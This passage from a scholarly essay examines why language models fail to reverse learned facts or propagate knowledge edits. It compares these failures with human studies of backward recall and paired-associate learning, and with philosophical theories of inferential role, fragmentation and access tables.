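The variety of the training text is one influence on whether models can answer questions using the facts they have learned. In another experiment with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could predict the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time, yet after training on questions about half of the people, they answered almost none about the other half. This was true even of a model that had roughly 7,000 parameters per person and had been trained on each biography 1,350 times. Repetition alone did not make the facts available for answering questions, but varying the biographies in the original training text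 improved the results.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyzes mathematically when later training makes stored facts available. The paper studies a simplified transformer that first learns facts through many combinations of relation and wording, called relation templates. If fine-tuning on questions then covers enough of these templates, the error on facts that fine-tuning never mentioned becomes exponentially small. Let N be the number of fine-tuning examples, K the multiplicity of the facts in the original training, and R the number of templates. If N × K is at most on the order of R, the model may have stored facts that it fails to recall in the new question format. This result concerns recall, which any inference from stored facts also needs.

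Facts that a model recalls equally well can differ in how much they help it learn something new. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact active if it supports new generalizations in a given task, and inert if the model can only recall it. To distinguish the two, they took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on statements about a fictional book in which the emblem of Italy shows a crab. The statements did not mention continents. If the model also gives "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data, it must be using what it already knew about where Munich is.

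Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could read the original answer from the model's internal activity. They took the activity at the end of the subject's name, reduced it to 16 numbers, z, and trained the classifier

P(answer | subject) = softmax(Wz + b)

where W and b are adjustable weights and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This classifier can only weigh the 16 numbers and add them up, so it succeeds when the model represents the answers in a simple, linear way. Its accuracy on subjects that it had not trained on, minus what it would score by always giving the most common answer, is the measure of how linear a relation is.

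Across 70 relations, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with how often a model gave the right label to new subjects, in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The correlation remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the relation, how common the subjects were in training text, and the numbers of answers and training subjects. A model can therefore recall where places are and still be unable to use that information to learn which emblem goes with each.

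The fine-tuned model's mistakes also suggest that the new labels attach to whatever simple pattern is already present in the representation of the name, even where the model would have given the right continent if asked. If the model gives "zebra" for Munich, for example, it has treated Munich as being in Asia. Answers inferred this way were more often among the classifier's top choices for the subject than among the model's own top choices before fine-tuning.

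These are correlations, and the inference is defeasible, since nothing in the fictional book guarantees that Munich shares Italy's emblem. Still, the result resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that models which inferred missing family facts represented "husband" and "wife" in a regular way. It also suggests a possible explanation to test for Balesni and colleagues' unexplained success. If the same property matters for strict inferences, Llama should most reliably combine the fact that Nadia's favourite language is Scala with those facts about Scala that a linear classifier can read from its representation of "Scala".

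## Forward and backward recall in people

The reversal curse seems strange partly because people don't appear to have it. Berglund and colleagues begin their paper with someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space and can then also say who the first woman in space was. They call this generalisation so basic that it seems trivial, but they cite no experiment showing that people make it. Later they add that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards and that psychologists have found backward recall harder in general, but say they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their models.

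The studies they cite on this point are mostly about repeating a list in reverse order. The Tereshkova question is a different task because it gives one half of a learned pair and asks for the other. People often struggle to reverse a list, but they usually recall a pair about equally well in either direction.

### Repeating a sequence backwards

Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *How do we perform backward serial recall?*, played lists of spoken digits to 24 adults, who repeated them aloud. The researchers first measured each person's span, the longest list they could repeat correctly at least three times out of six. The average span was 7.7 digits forwards and 5.7 backwards. Each person then did 100 trials in each direction, with lists as long as their own span. On the lists they got right, people took about 0.49 seconds per digit going forwards and 0.83 seconds going backwards.

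According to an old explanation, people store a list in forward order only, and recall it backwards by silently running through it from the start, reporting the last item, then running through it again to reach the item before that. People who do this should speed up as they go, because each run is shorter than the one before. Only two of the 24 participants clearly showed this pattern and also reported using the method. Most described a mixture of strategies, such as splitting the digits into groups.

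How much harder it is to recall a sequence backwards also depends on the material. In another experiment, Norris and colleagues had 16 people watch circles light up and then tap them in order. Span fell only from 5.8 to 5.2 when people had to reverse the order, and they tapped almost as fast. A 2017 review by Donolato, Giofrè and Mammarella, *Differences in Verbal and Visuospatial Forward and Backward Order Recall*, also reports that backward recall is worse for verbal sequences but not always for spatial ones. Even with words, backward recall may only be slower. In *Forward and Backward Recall* (2003), Thomas, Milner and Haberlandt had people memorise lists of four to six words and told them the direction only afterwards. Backward recall was slower but, according to Norris and colleagues, no less accurate overall.

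People can score close to zero on a reversal task if it is hard enough. *Neurocognitive signatures of phonemic sequencing in expert backward speakers* describes two people who can talk backwards by reversing the order of the sounds. Ordinary speakers repeated 90% of test sentences correctly in the normal direction and 0.4% in reverse, while the two experts repeated 88% and 56% correctly in reverse. But answering a question about Tereshkova doesn't require reversing a whole sentence sound by sound, as this task does.

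### Recalling either half of a pair

In a paired-associate experiment, people study pairs of items, then see one item from each pair and try to recall the other. A forward test gives the first item, and a backward test gives the second. In *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002), Kahana had 15 students study six lists, each with 12 pairs of unrelated nouns. Each pair appeared on a screen one, three or five times, for two seconds each time, and the students read it aloud from left to right. Before the test, the students compared patterns until they got 30 in a row right, to prevent them from keeping the last few pairs in mind.

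Participants recalled 56.9% of the words on forward tests and 56.5% on backward tests. The scores remained close as learning improved, at 33% and 34% for pairs shown once and 73% and 72% for pairs shown five times. Guessing among the other words on the list would be right less than 5% of the time, so backward recall was far above chance even after one two-second exposure.

This result is typical of the decades of similar experiments that Kahana reviews, most of which found no significant difference between the directions. Where there was a difference, it was usually smaller than 10%. Neither that review nor the other paired-associate experiments described here report anything like the near-total failure of language models in the untrained direction. Someone might still find a human learner who knows a pair well in one direction and is at chance in the other, but that would be very surprising.

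Some of the small asymmetries in human recall do not depend on order. People who learn an adjective with a noun recall the adjective from the noun more easily than the noun from the adjective, whichever word came first. The direction in which Berglund and colleagues' models succeeded did change with the word order of their training sentences. The human result still suggests caution about questions on celebrities and their parents, because a famous name may be a better cue than an obscure one.

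Other asymmetries come from practice at giving the answer. In the anticipation method, learners see the first word of each pair and try to say the second before it appears, so they repeatedly produce the second word but only read the first. Forward recall is then better than backward recall. The usual explanation, as Kahana describes it, is that producing a word makes it easier to recall later. This kind of practice also mattered in Coda-Forno and his colleagues' models, which scored zero on reverse questions without it. In people, it only gives one direction an advantage.

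The comparison has limits. Kahana's students knew he might test them in either direction, so they could prepare for both, whereas ordinary next-token training doesn't prepare a model for the reverse question. The experiment also took only about an hour, so it doesn't measure how well people reverse something they learned years ago. And the experiments used pairs of unrelated nouns rather than statements, so they support the claim about Tereshkova only indirectly, by showing that people can retrieve the first item from the second, which the models fail to do.

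### One association or two

Equal scores in both directions do not show that people store a pair as a single association. They could store two separate links that happen to be equally strong on average. Kahana expresses the choice with the same kind of matrix memory that earlier illustrated next-token training. Let **a** and **b** be column vectors for the two words. Studying the pair changes the memory matrix W by

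ΔW = γ₁ **b** **a**ᵀ + γ₂ **a** **b**ᵀ

The first term lets **a** retrieve **b**, and the second lets **b** retrieve **a**. The first term alone allows only forward recall. The memory has two separate links if the strengths γ₁ and γ₂ vary independently from pair to pair, but it behaves as though it had one link if they are always equal.

These possibilities make different predictions about individual pairs. If the links are independent, knowing that someone recalled a pair forwards tells us nothing about whether they will recall it backwards. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions, and measured the agreement with a statistic called Yule's Q:

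Q = (RR × WW − RW × WR) / (RR × WW + RW × WR)

RR is the number of pairs recalled correctly on both tests, WW the number missed on both, RW the number recalled only on the first, and WR the number recalled only on the second. If someone recalls 50 pairs on both tests, misses 40 on both, and recalls five only on the first and five only on the second, Q is 0.98. If results on the first test don't predict results on the second, Q is 0.

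The average Q was 0.88 when both tests went in the same direction and 0.91 when they went in opposite directions. Some agreement is inevitable, because some pairs are easier than others and people can learn from the first test. But if the forward and backward links were independent, agreement should have been lower when the direction changed, and it was not. Kahana favours a single association, but allows that two links whose strengths rise and fall together would also fit the results.

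Caplan, Glaholt and McIntosh (2006), in *Linking Associative and Serial List Memory*, repeated the test with 42 people and added lists of three words. Changing direction lowered the agreement slightly for pairs and considerably more for triples. They attribute the difference to competition between words. Someone who has learned the triple A, B, C and has to say what came before B must avoid answering C, and the competing word changes when the question is reversed. A pair has no third word to interfere. On this account, pairs and long lists lie on a single scale, and order matters more when items have more neighbours.

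The strongest challenge to the single-association view comes from an experiment that tests whether practice in one direction improves recall in the other. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, had people learn unrelated pairs, such as "baker" and "mountain", and related ones, such as "teacher" and "classroom". They tested all the pairs repeatedly, switching direction each time and showing the right answer after every response. If a pair has one association, a forward test should also improve recall on the next backward test, whereas if it has two, improvement should appear only on the next forward test.

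Performance on unrelated pairs rose steadily from test to test, while performance on related pairs improved only between tests in the same direction. In the second experiment, with 30 people and a different set of words, accuracy on unrelated pairs rose by 24 percentage points from the first test (forward) to the second (backward), compared with a statistically insignificant 3 points for related pairs. Accuracy on related pairs then rose by 9 points on the third test, which was forward again, so it still had room to improve.

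Popov and colleagues suggest that people who study a pair of related words also store the relation between them. That relation may differ by direction, since a teacher works in a classroom, while a classroom is a workplace for a teacher. Facts about parents and children have this structure too, so related pairs are perhaps a better comparison than unrelated ones for many of the tests on models.

Even so, nothing like the reversal curse appeared. Accuracy on related pairs was at ceiling from the third test onwards, whichever word the researchers gave as the cue. People can apparently strengthen the two directions separately and still recall in both. So if Coda-Forno and his colleagues are right that repaired models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, this alone would not set the models apart from people. Ordinary autoregressive models differ from people in that learning a fact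 in one direction gives them almost no ability to recall it in the other.

### Reversible symbols in people and monkeys

Psychologists who study learning in people and animals call an untrained reversal of this kind symmetry. Someone who has learned to pick picture B on seeing picture A should also pick A on seeing B. Symmetry is part of Murray Sidman's definition of equivalence, in which a learner who has been taught some of the links between a set of stimuli supplies the rest. Equivalence also requires transitivity, so someone who has learned to go from A to B and from B to C should be able to go from A to C. People, including young children, often pass tests of both without extra training. Other animals usually fail the symmetry test, although researchers have reported successes with a sea lion and, under special procedures, with pigeons. Researchers still dispute how much the human ability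 depends on language.

Picking from a few pictures is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to free recall, so these tests are easier than the ones on which language models score zero. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2023), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, taught people and macaque monkeys to associate pairs of images, or images and sounds, that always came in the same order. Instead of asking for an answer, they used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to look for signs of surprise when the second item was wrong. Some of these trials ran in the learned order and others in reverse.

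The human brains showed surprise responses in both the learned and the reversed order, across a wide network of high-level areas within and beyond the language network. The monkeys' brains showed these responses only in the learned order, mostly in sensory areas. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues propose that people may have evolved a brain network for treating symbols as reversible.

Their measure resembles Berglund and colleagues' log-probability test, since neither requires the learner to produce the right answer. People showed the reversed expectation but GPT-3 did not, so on this test the models look more like the monkeys.

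The journal's editors judged the study's human evidence solid but its macaque evidence "necessarily incomplete", because the two species differ in how they learned the pairs and in their life experience, in ways that are hard to quantify. People, unlike laboratory monkeys, have spent years linking words to things and things to words, so the difference in results could come from that experience as well as from the structure of the brain. The same uncertainty applies to language models, some of which learn to reverse facts after enough training on examples in both directions.

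### Corrections that people remember but don't use

People do much less well when they have to carry a correction through to other beliefs. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers who could recall the correction still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and many later experiments have found it with other material.

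This parallels the failures after knowledge edits more closely than anything in the research on human recall parallels the reversal curse. Like Zhong and colleagues' edited models, Johnson and Seifert's readers could state the new fact but often failed to use it when answering other questions. In both cases, someone who asked only about the correction itself would overestimate how far it had spread.

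The causes may be quite different. Unlike an edited model, the readers saw both the original report and its withdrawal. They may not have fully trusted the correction, and could reasonably have doubted it. The correction also left the explosions unexplained. Readers rely less on the withdrawn information when the correction supplies another explanation, such as evidence of arson, which suggests that they keep using it partly because they have nothing to replace it.

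The questions about the fire also have no strictly correct answers, since an empty closet doesn't settle what caused the explosions. A multi-hop question about the spouse of a new head of state does have a strictly correct answer, and a person who knew both facts would rarely miss it. The human failure therefore shows that people can understand every word of a correction and still integrate it poorly, but it is not evidence that they miss strict, one-step consequences as often as edited models do.

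## Whether the failures show fragmentary inferential roles

Johnson and Seifert's readers failed to use a correction that they understood, and nobody would conclude that "closet" had lost part of its meaning for them. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) draws a more drastic conclusion about language models, arguing that a model learns a separate internal pathway for each syntactic form and does not understand the relation they share. The inferential roles it learns would then be fragmentary, because the model would make some of the inferences that belong to a word's role but lack others that are equally part of it.

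The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. Having the role of "A is B" includes being disposed to infer "B is A".
2. Models that have learned "A is B" through training, or have received a new fact through an edit, lack dispositions of this kind.
3. The lack belongs to the model's inferential roles. It does not come from retrieval, from the method that put the fact in the weights, or from the test.

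### What the role requires

The first premise is plausible when "is" expresses identity, or when a description fits only one person, because the reversed statement then follows in one step. Other examples require additional premises. *Comprehension Without Competence* represents the question about Tom Cruise's mother with a rule that leads from Mother(x, y) to Son(y, x), but the rule fails when y is a daughter. That Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother entails only that he is her child, so concluding that he is her son also requires the premise that he is male.

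Role theorists also don't require a thinker to make every valid inference. Stich (1978) points out in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that people do not draw every conclusion logic permits and may be psychologically unable to draw some of them. Still, if the inferential role of an identity statement includes any inference, it includes the one from "A is B" to "B is A".

The bigger difficulty is that "disposed to infer" could mean either being able to move from "A is B" to "B is A" when considering both, or being able to answer a question about B with A when the fact is available only from memory. Harman's definition is close to the first, since his disposition operates when a person considers whether the conclusion is true. Someone asked "Is Daphne Barrington the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?" has that conclusion to consider, while someone asked "Who directed it?" has to find it.

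### What the models lack

The second premise is true of recall. Autoregressive models that learn a new fact in one order almost never produce it in the reverse order, and in Berglund and colleagues' tests, training did not even make the right name more likely than a random one. But these models could usually reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) classifies the reversal curse as a failure of logical reasoning, which it describes as ensuring that premises support conclusions. That classification seems wrong, because the models can usually draw the conclusion when the prompt contains the premise.

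The argument's two premises are therefore hard to make true together. If the disposition is the ability to move between statements under consideration, the first premise is plausible but the second is mostly false of large models. If the disposition includes recall, the second premise is true of many models, but the first implies that understanding "is" requires a good memory.

A defender can reply that we draw on most beliefs from memory when we reason. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. A stored fact that supports no inferences unless a question names the right person falls well short of that. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the third premise, because the defender has to show that the shortfall is more than poor retrieval.

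### Other explanations for the lack

For knowledge edits, the third premise is weak. Slocum and colleagues' comparison suggests that much of the failure comes from the editing method, and many benchmark questions test consequences that are likely but not certain. The better evidence comes from edited models that could state each fact a multi-hop question required but failed to combine them. But these models did considerably better when they wrote out their reasoning, so they could still use the facts together.

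Reversal tests avoid some of these problems, since they use the same next-token objective as ordinary training and can test for a strict consequence. The main alternative explanation is then a failure of retrieval. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* supports this explanation by showing that models trained only on "A is the father of B" answered "Who is the son of A?" much better than "Who is the father of B?". The paper claims to verify that a failure to understand inverse relations does not cause the reversal curse. That claim is too strong, because the models could have succeeded without using the inverse rule, and the paper does not test transitive, antisymmetric or hierarchical relations. Even so, a missing rule can't explain why the models did better on one question than the other.

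*Comprehension Without Competence* rejects explanations of the reversal curse based on training data. It claims that the cause is architectural, so showing a model both orders equally often cannot solve the problem. Yet it also attributes the curse to "A is B" patterns greatly outnumbering "B is A" patterns. If that imbalance is the cause, correcting it should help, and Golovneva and colleagues found that training in both directions does help. Ma and colleagues' identity bridge also helped, without any change to the architecture.

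These results are consistent with a weaker version of the claim. Training in both orders might give a model two pathways that produce the right answers, without a unified grasp of the relation. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno and his colleagues report evidence of this for repaired models. They expected a fact to be more closely linked to its reverse than to an unrelated fact, though not represented identically, since the two wordings can differ in emphasis. They found little sign of this closer link.

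An inferential role is a pattern of inferences, and two stored entries can support the same pattern as one, so having two entries does not by itself make a role fragmentary. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, who notes that some book buyers care only whether a book ships quickly, not whether it comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand. Separate storage matters more when a fact is corrected, because a model with two entries might accept the correction in one direction and keep its old answer in the other, which would be poor integration.

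### A web with missing links

Even if the argument succeeded and a model's web of inferences had gaps everywhere, meaning holism could still be true of the model, because the remaining links could fix the meanings of all its words. Ten words have 90 possible one-way links between them, but ten links arranged in a ring are enough to lead from any word to any other. Every meaning could still depend on every other without the other 80 links. The model's words might differ in meaning from ours, but a strict holist already expects that of any two speakers who disagree about anything.

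On the strict holist view, editing one fact in this web changes all the meanings in it, even if no other answer changes. The unchanged answers would be evidence against holism only with a further premise that holism doesn't include, such as that a change in a word's meaning must change which sentences a speaker accepts.

High integration is, if anything, harder for a strict holist to describe than low integration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, drawing a new conclusion adds a belief and so changes the meanings of the words in it. The premises and the conclusion then use the same words with different meanings, so the inference is strictly invalid. If a model carried an edit through to 50 other answers, this problem would arise for each of them.

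Integration is also possible without holism. A genealogy program might store only each person's sex and parents, and compute siblings, cousins and grandparents when asked. If a user corrects one parent, every answer that depends on that parent changes. An atomist could still hold that each name in the program gets its meaning separately, from the person the programmer assigned it to.

A model whose words fell into groups with no inferential links between them would be a more serious counterexample to the claim that all its meanings are interdependent. Missing reversals and outdated answers after edits fall far short of showing that kind of separation.

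### Where the gaps are

Every reversal test uses particular names, a relation word and a source for the fact, so a failure could come from any of these. Changing one at a time helps to separate their effects.

GPT-3's accuracy on reversed questions rises from almost zero to almost 100% when the fact is in the prompt instead of the weights, with the same names and relation. Yihua Zhu and colleagues found that when the fact stays in the weights and the question still starts from A, changing "father" to "son" reduces accuracy only a little. GPT-5 can recall most facts about well-known people and events in reverse, though its training text probably presented many of them in both orders.

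These results suggest that the gap is between a particular name or description and what the model has stored about it. The model still makes many correct inferences with the relation words. It already knows the word "director", so its failure to get from the new phrase "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" to Barrington's name is not evidence that it misunderstands directing.

A similar point comes up in debates about whether a phrase's meaning depends only on its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of inferring from "is a pet fish" that something weighs less than three ounces, which neither "pet" nor "fish" supports alone. The link from the description to Barrington likewise belongs to the whole phrase. A holist could also count it in the role of "director", as Block counts "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" in the role of "it's a pet", but it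 would be one of a very large number of links in that role.

Some models do have gaps in their grasp of relational and logical words. Yihua Zhu and colleagues' models scored near zero on inverse relations between new people until they had trained on enough examples, and Hase and colleagues' small transformer apparently never learned what "not" means. A model's ability to reverse a statement can also depend on the other words in it. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini reversed statements less reliably when nonsense words replaced names, even with the facts in the prompt. A model can therefore reverse most familiar kinds of sentence without having a rule that works for all words.

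Failures after edits are distributed differently and do not seem to be confined to obscure names. In Cohen and colleagues' tests of GPT-J, ROME edits to popular subjects spread much less than edits to randomly chosen ones, although the two samples of questions differed. One plausible reason is that an edit to a well-known name has to displace many established answers, whereas a name that the model has met in only one kind of sentence has too few associations leading to it.

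### Isolated states, compartments and access tables

Philosophers have several models of how a person can have information in one part of the mind and fail to use it elsewhere. Stich distinguishes beliefs from what he calls subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs. He imagines a fluent speaker who stores a rule of grammar, *r*, but can't state it. She may come to believe that if *r* is true, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken, but she won't conclude that he is mistaken. A linguist who explicitly believes *r* probably will. The speaker's stored rule helps her to understand sentences and judge their grammar, so it has some inferential connections, but far fewer than a belief has.

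Some facts in language models have something like a fragmentary inferential role. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies that lacked variety, the models could use the facts in them for very little besides continuing the text.

A fact that a model can recall from one direction is less isolated, because the model can state it when asked about A and then use the written statement as a premise. Stich notes that in people, inferential integration goes together with conscious access, which usually lets them report a belief, and he suspects that this is no accident. In a language model, written reasoning provides a simple link between reporting a fact and using it.

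In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis illustrates a different model with a mistake of his own. He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explains that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Neither contained all three, so he didn't notice the contradiction. Once he put the beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

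Lewis is inclined to think that each fragment contains all the logical consequences of its contents, though he concedes that this would need a strenuous defence. On this view, an inference can fail only if its premises are in different fragments, so an inference from a single premise cannot fail.

Fragmentation fits Balesni and colleagues' results on two-hop questions well, since their models had learned both facts but usually could not combine them without written reasoning. It also fits Slocum and colleagues' false law of gravity, which their model used in one task and rejected in another. It fits edited models less well. An old belief that survived in another compartment should produce the old answer, but when these models failed, they usually gave evasive answers or new wrong ones.

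The fragmentation explanation does not fit the reversal curse. "B is A" follows from "A is B" alone, so any fragment that contains one should contain the other. The need for an extra premise about Tom Cruise's sex doesn't explain the failure either. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, which does not require knowing the child's sex, and it still failed for most of the parents.

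A defender of Lewis's model could say that a question giving Barrington's name activates the fragment containing the fact about her, but a question giving the title of her work does not. This is possible, but it explains little without an account of which questions activate which fragments.

Elga and Rayo's access tables supply the missing detail. Their first example is the reverse phone book, which lists the same names and numbers as an ordinary phone book but in order of number. Someone with only the ordinary book has the information needed to identify a caller from a number, but might have to check hundreds of pages to find it. Elga and Rayo call information accessible only if it is immediately available, so a model that finds a reversed fact through written reasoning is more like someone searching the ordinary book than someone who owns the reverse one.

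Elga and Rayo's second example is almost exactly the reversal curse in a person. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows her, he immediately replies that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he insists that he knows it but can't answer. Elga and Rayo argue that we can't explain this just by saying whether Jack believes that Ogden lives in 23-H, since he should be able to answer both questions if he believes it and neither if he doesn't.

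The word "confused" would not fully describe Jack, because people can be confused in opposite ways. Elga and Rayo imagine one witness who picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a man without a beard, and another who does the reverse. An access table can distinguish these witnesses. It can also distinguish models that learned the same fact worded in different orders, as in this simplified table based on Lin and colleagues' results.

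| What the question gives | Fact learned with the name first | Fact learned with the description first |
|---|---|---|
| The name, with the description as the answer | Available | Mostly unavailable |
| The description, with the name as the answer | Mostly unavailable | Available |
| The description and a choice of four names | Mostly available | Unavailable |

In later work, Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, assign a separate credence function, which gives degrees of belief, to each condition in which an agent makes a choice. For a fact learned with the name first, let P₁ apply when the question gives the name and P₂ when it gives the description:

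P₁(A is B) = P₁(B is A) = high

P₂(A is B) = P₂(B is A) = low

Elga and Rayo prefer to define these credence functions over possible worlds. Each function must then give the same credence to any two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds, so each is consistent by itself and the conflict is between the functions. The functions describe a pattern in the model's answers and don't measure the probabilities it assigns to strings of words.

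Critics could object that such tables only redescribe the behaviour. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't refer to anything psychological and so doesn't make theories of belief more explanatory. Elga and Rayo accept that access tables are neutral about the underlying mechanism, but warn that a table with too many specific rows would become a mere list of dispositions. For language models, research on training provides much of the explanation that the tables leave out. Whether a model had to produce a name during training predicts fairly well whether it can answer a reverse question with that name. The multiple-choice row needs a further explanation, such as Lin and colleagues' proposal that models tend to begin recall from names.

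If a model answers a question but not its converse, an access table therefore describes it better than isolated states or compartments do. The table doesn't settle whether the model believes the fact. Elga and Rayo deny that access in one condition is enough for belief, and suggest ascribing a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes in-between cases in which neither ascribing a belief nor denying it is quite right. A fact that a model can use in only one direction seems to be such a case. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria. If those words have their ordinary meanings, a one-way fact would do well on accuracy and badly on coherence.

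### Fragmentary roles or poor access

The best argument that the roles are fragmentary is that a role cannot be separated from access to it. On a dispositional theory, a belief's role is what it does in the thinker's psychology, and a fact that a model cannot retrieve has no effect there. The failures also go beyond reversed word order, since models were able to recite a codebook but not to encode with it.

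If Wang and Sun's binding hypothesis is right, names are fragmented too. A network that does not represent Tom Smith the subject and Tom Smith the answer as the same person uses his name almost as if it were two names, each with part of the inferential role. Coda-Forno and his colleagues recommend training that would couple the two directions of a fact, for instance through shared keys or a penalty for inconsistency. If they are right that even repaired models lack this coupling, a model can answer correctly in both directions while the two remain separate, and the separation would show again when a fact changed.

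Jack's example supports the view that the roles are intact. Nobody would infer from his groan that he doesn't understand "apartment" or "the person in", because he would follow the inference immediately if someone reminded him of the fact. Large models do much the same when the fact is in the prompt. They also still have the surrounding knowledge, which Mrs T had lost.

Jack's lapse concerns one neighbour, while a model's failures can affect every new fact it learns in one order. A closer comparison would be someone who could reverse any sentence she read but could never recall a newly learned fact when given its second half. She would seem to have a strange memory but understand "is" perfectly well. This is only an intuition about an imaginary case, but it suggests that a retrieval problem can be systematic without being a problem of understanding.

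For relational words in large models, the case for intact roles seems stronger, because intact roles explain both why the models succeed when the premise is in the prompt and why they fail when they must recall it from memory. The binding hypothesis could change this assessment, but nobody has yet shown that pretrained models have the inconsistency it describes. The argument doesn't cover small models that cannot apply "father" and "son" to new people, since they fail even when the premise is in the prompt.

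A little-known name such as "Daphne Barrington" has almost no role in a model apart from the links that a few training sentences gave it. If those links run in only one direction, a large part of the name's role is missing on any dispositional view. A person who had read only one sentence about her would also know little about her, but could probably use that sentence in both directions.

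## What the failures mean for theories that identify meaning with inferential role

The difficulty raised by the invented name "Daphne Barrington" also arises with a real one, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the name of Tom Cruise's mother. Theorists who hold that a name's meaning consists wholly or partly in its inferential role have to say what "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" meant when GPT-4 used it in 2023. The model could give the name when asked who Cruise's mother was, but could not name Cruise when asked who her son was. Newer models have probably been trained on the fact in both orders because the example has become well known, but the same question arises for any name a model has learned in only one order.

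Suppose a knowledge edit makes a model name Ann Keller, an invented person, as Tom Cruise's mother. The edited model might still answer "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" when asked for the mother of the actor who plays Ethan Hunt in the *Mission: Impossible* films.

### Who applies role semantics to language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, respond to the claim that a system trained only on text has no meanings because it has no contact with the things words refer to. They argue that reference doesn't determine the meaning of many words. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, because what makes it a stamp is its relation to payment, letters and delivery. Once a model assigns high probability to the claim that people put stamps on letters so that someone will deliver them, it has acquired important parts of these words'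 roles. They also cite evidence that models trained on text recover much of the structure of colour space, and that word representations learned from different languages match well enough to support translation.

Piantadosi and Hill hold that researchers can tell which meanings a model has only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or objective. By that standard, Coda-Forno and colleagues' comparison of a network's activity for a fact and its reverse is the right kind of evidence. Piantadosi and Hill wrote a year before Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse, and they discuss neither failed reversals nor failed edits.

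Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to language models. A model learns to go from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit" from examples of use, without a programmer supplying a logical rule, and they compare this to Sellars's material inferences. They acknowledge that Brandom's theory deals with whole propositions, whereas networks process continuous vectors, and they leave open whether models really use concepts in reasoning. They credit Borg (2025) and Havlík with suggesting an inferential approach to language models before them.

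Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, criticises John Searle's claim that computers have syntax but no semantics. Even a machine that manipulates symbols by rule has to identify each symbol and its position among the others. Havlík counts this as minimal semantic content, so a system can have some meaning even if it has very little.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, identifies five standard positions in the debate. Four of them grant language models inferential semantics, the part of meaning that concerns relations between pieces of text. He equates having inferential semantics with having a world model, which he describes as a graph of concepts that covers a good part of everyday life and has at least partly recognisable links. He finds it odd to deny that language models have a world model, given how well they detect entailments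 and synonyms.

Arai and Tsugawa do not discuss reversal or editing failures, and neither does Søgaard in his main text. The omission matters more for Arai and Tsugawa, because Brandom uses two-way substitution to explain what a singular term is. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then "Mary Lee Pfeiffer owned a boat" implies "Tom Cruise's mother owned a boat", and vice versa. Replacing one predicate with another often gives a valid inference in only one direction. For example, "she is a mother" implies "she is a parent", but "she is a parent" does not imply "she is a mother". A model that can get from the description to the name but not back therefore treats two singular terms somewhat as a competent speaker treats two predicates.

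Arai and Tsugawa concede that models do not sort words into categories by testing substitutions. They suggest that induction heads, a type of attention mechanism, may serve a similar function. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the word that followed it more likely. But it searches only the prompt, so it can't help with a fact stored in the weights. Even for facts in the prompt, it repeats the original order, so models must reverse those facts by some other means.

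### Partial meaning

A theorist who takes roles to be dispositions can accept that some of a model's words have only part of their usual meaning. Piantadosi and Hill already allow for this. People used "water" meaningfully before anyone knew its chemical composition, and the discovery that it is H₂O enriched the concept. Learning to name Pfeiffer's son might similarly enrich a name that already had some role. GPT-4 could give the name when asked who Cruise's mother was, and it could presumably infer from the name alone that Pfeiffer was a person, probably a woman, and had parents.

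The comparison with water is imperfect because people who didn't know its composition lacked a fact, whereas GPT-4 had the fact about Pfeiffer but couldn't use it when the question began with her name. An account of how meaning grows with knowledge doesn't specify how to count knowledge that is available for one question but not another.

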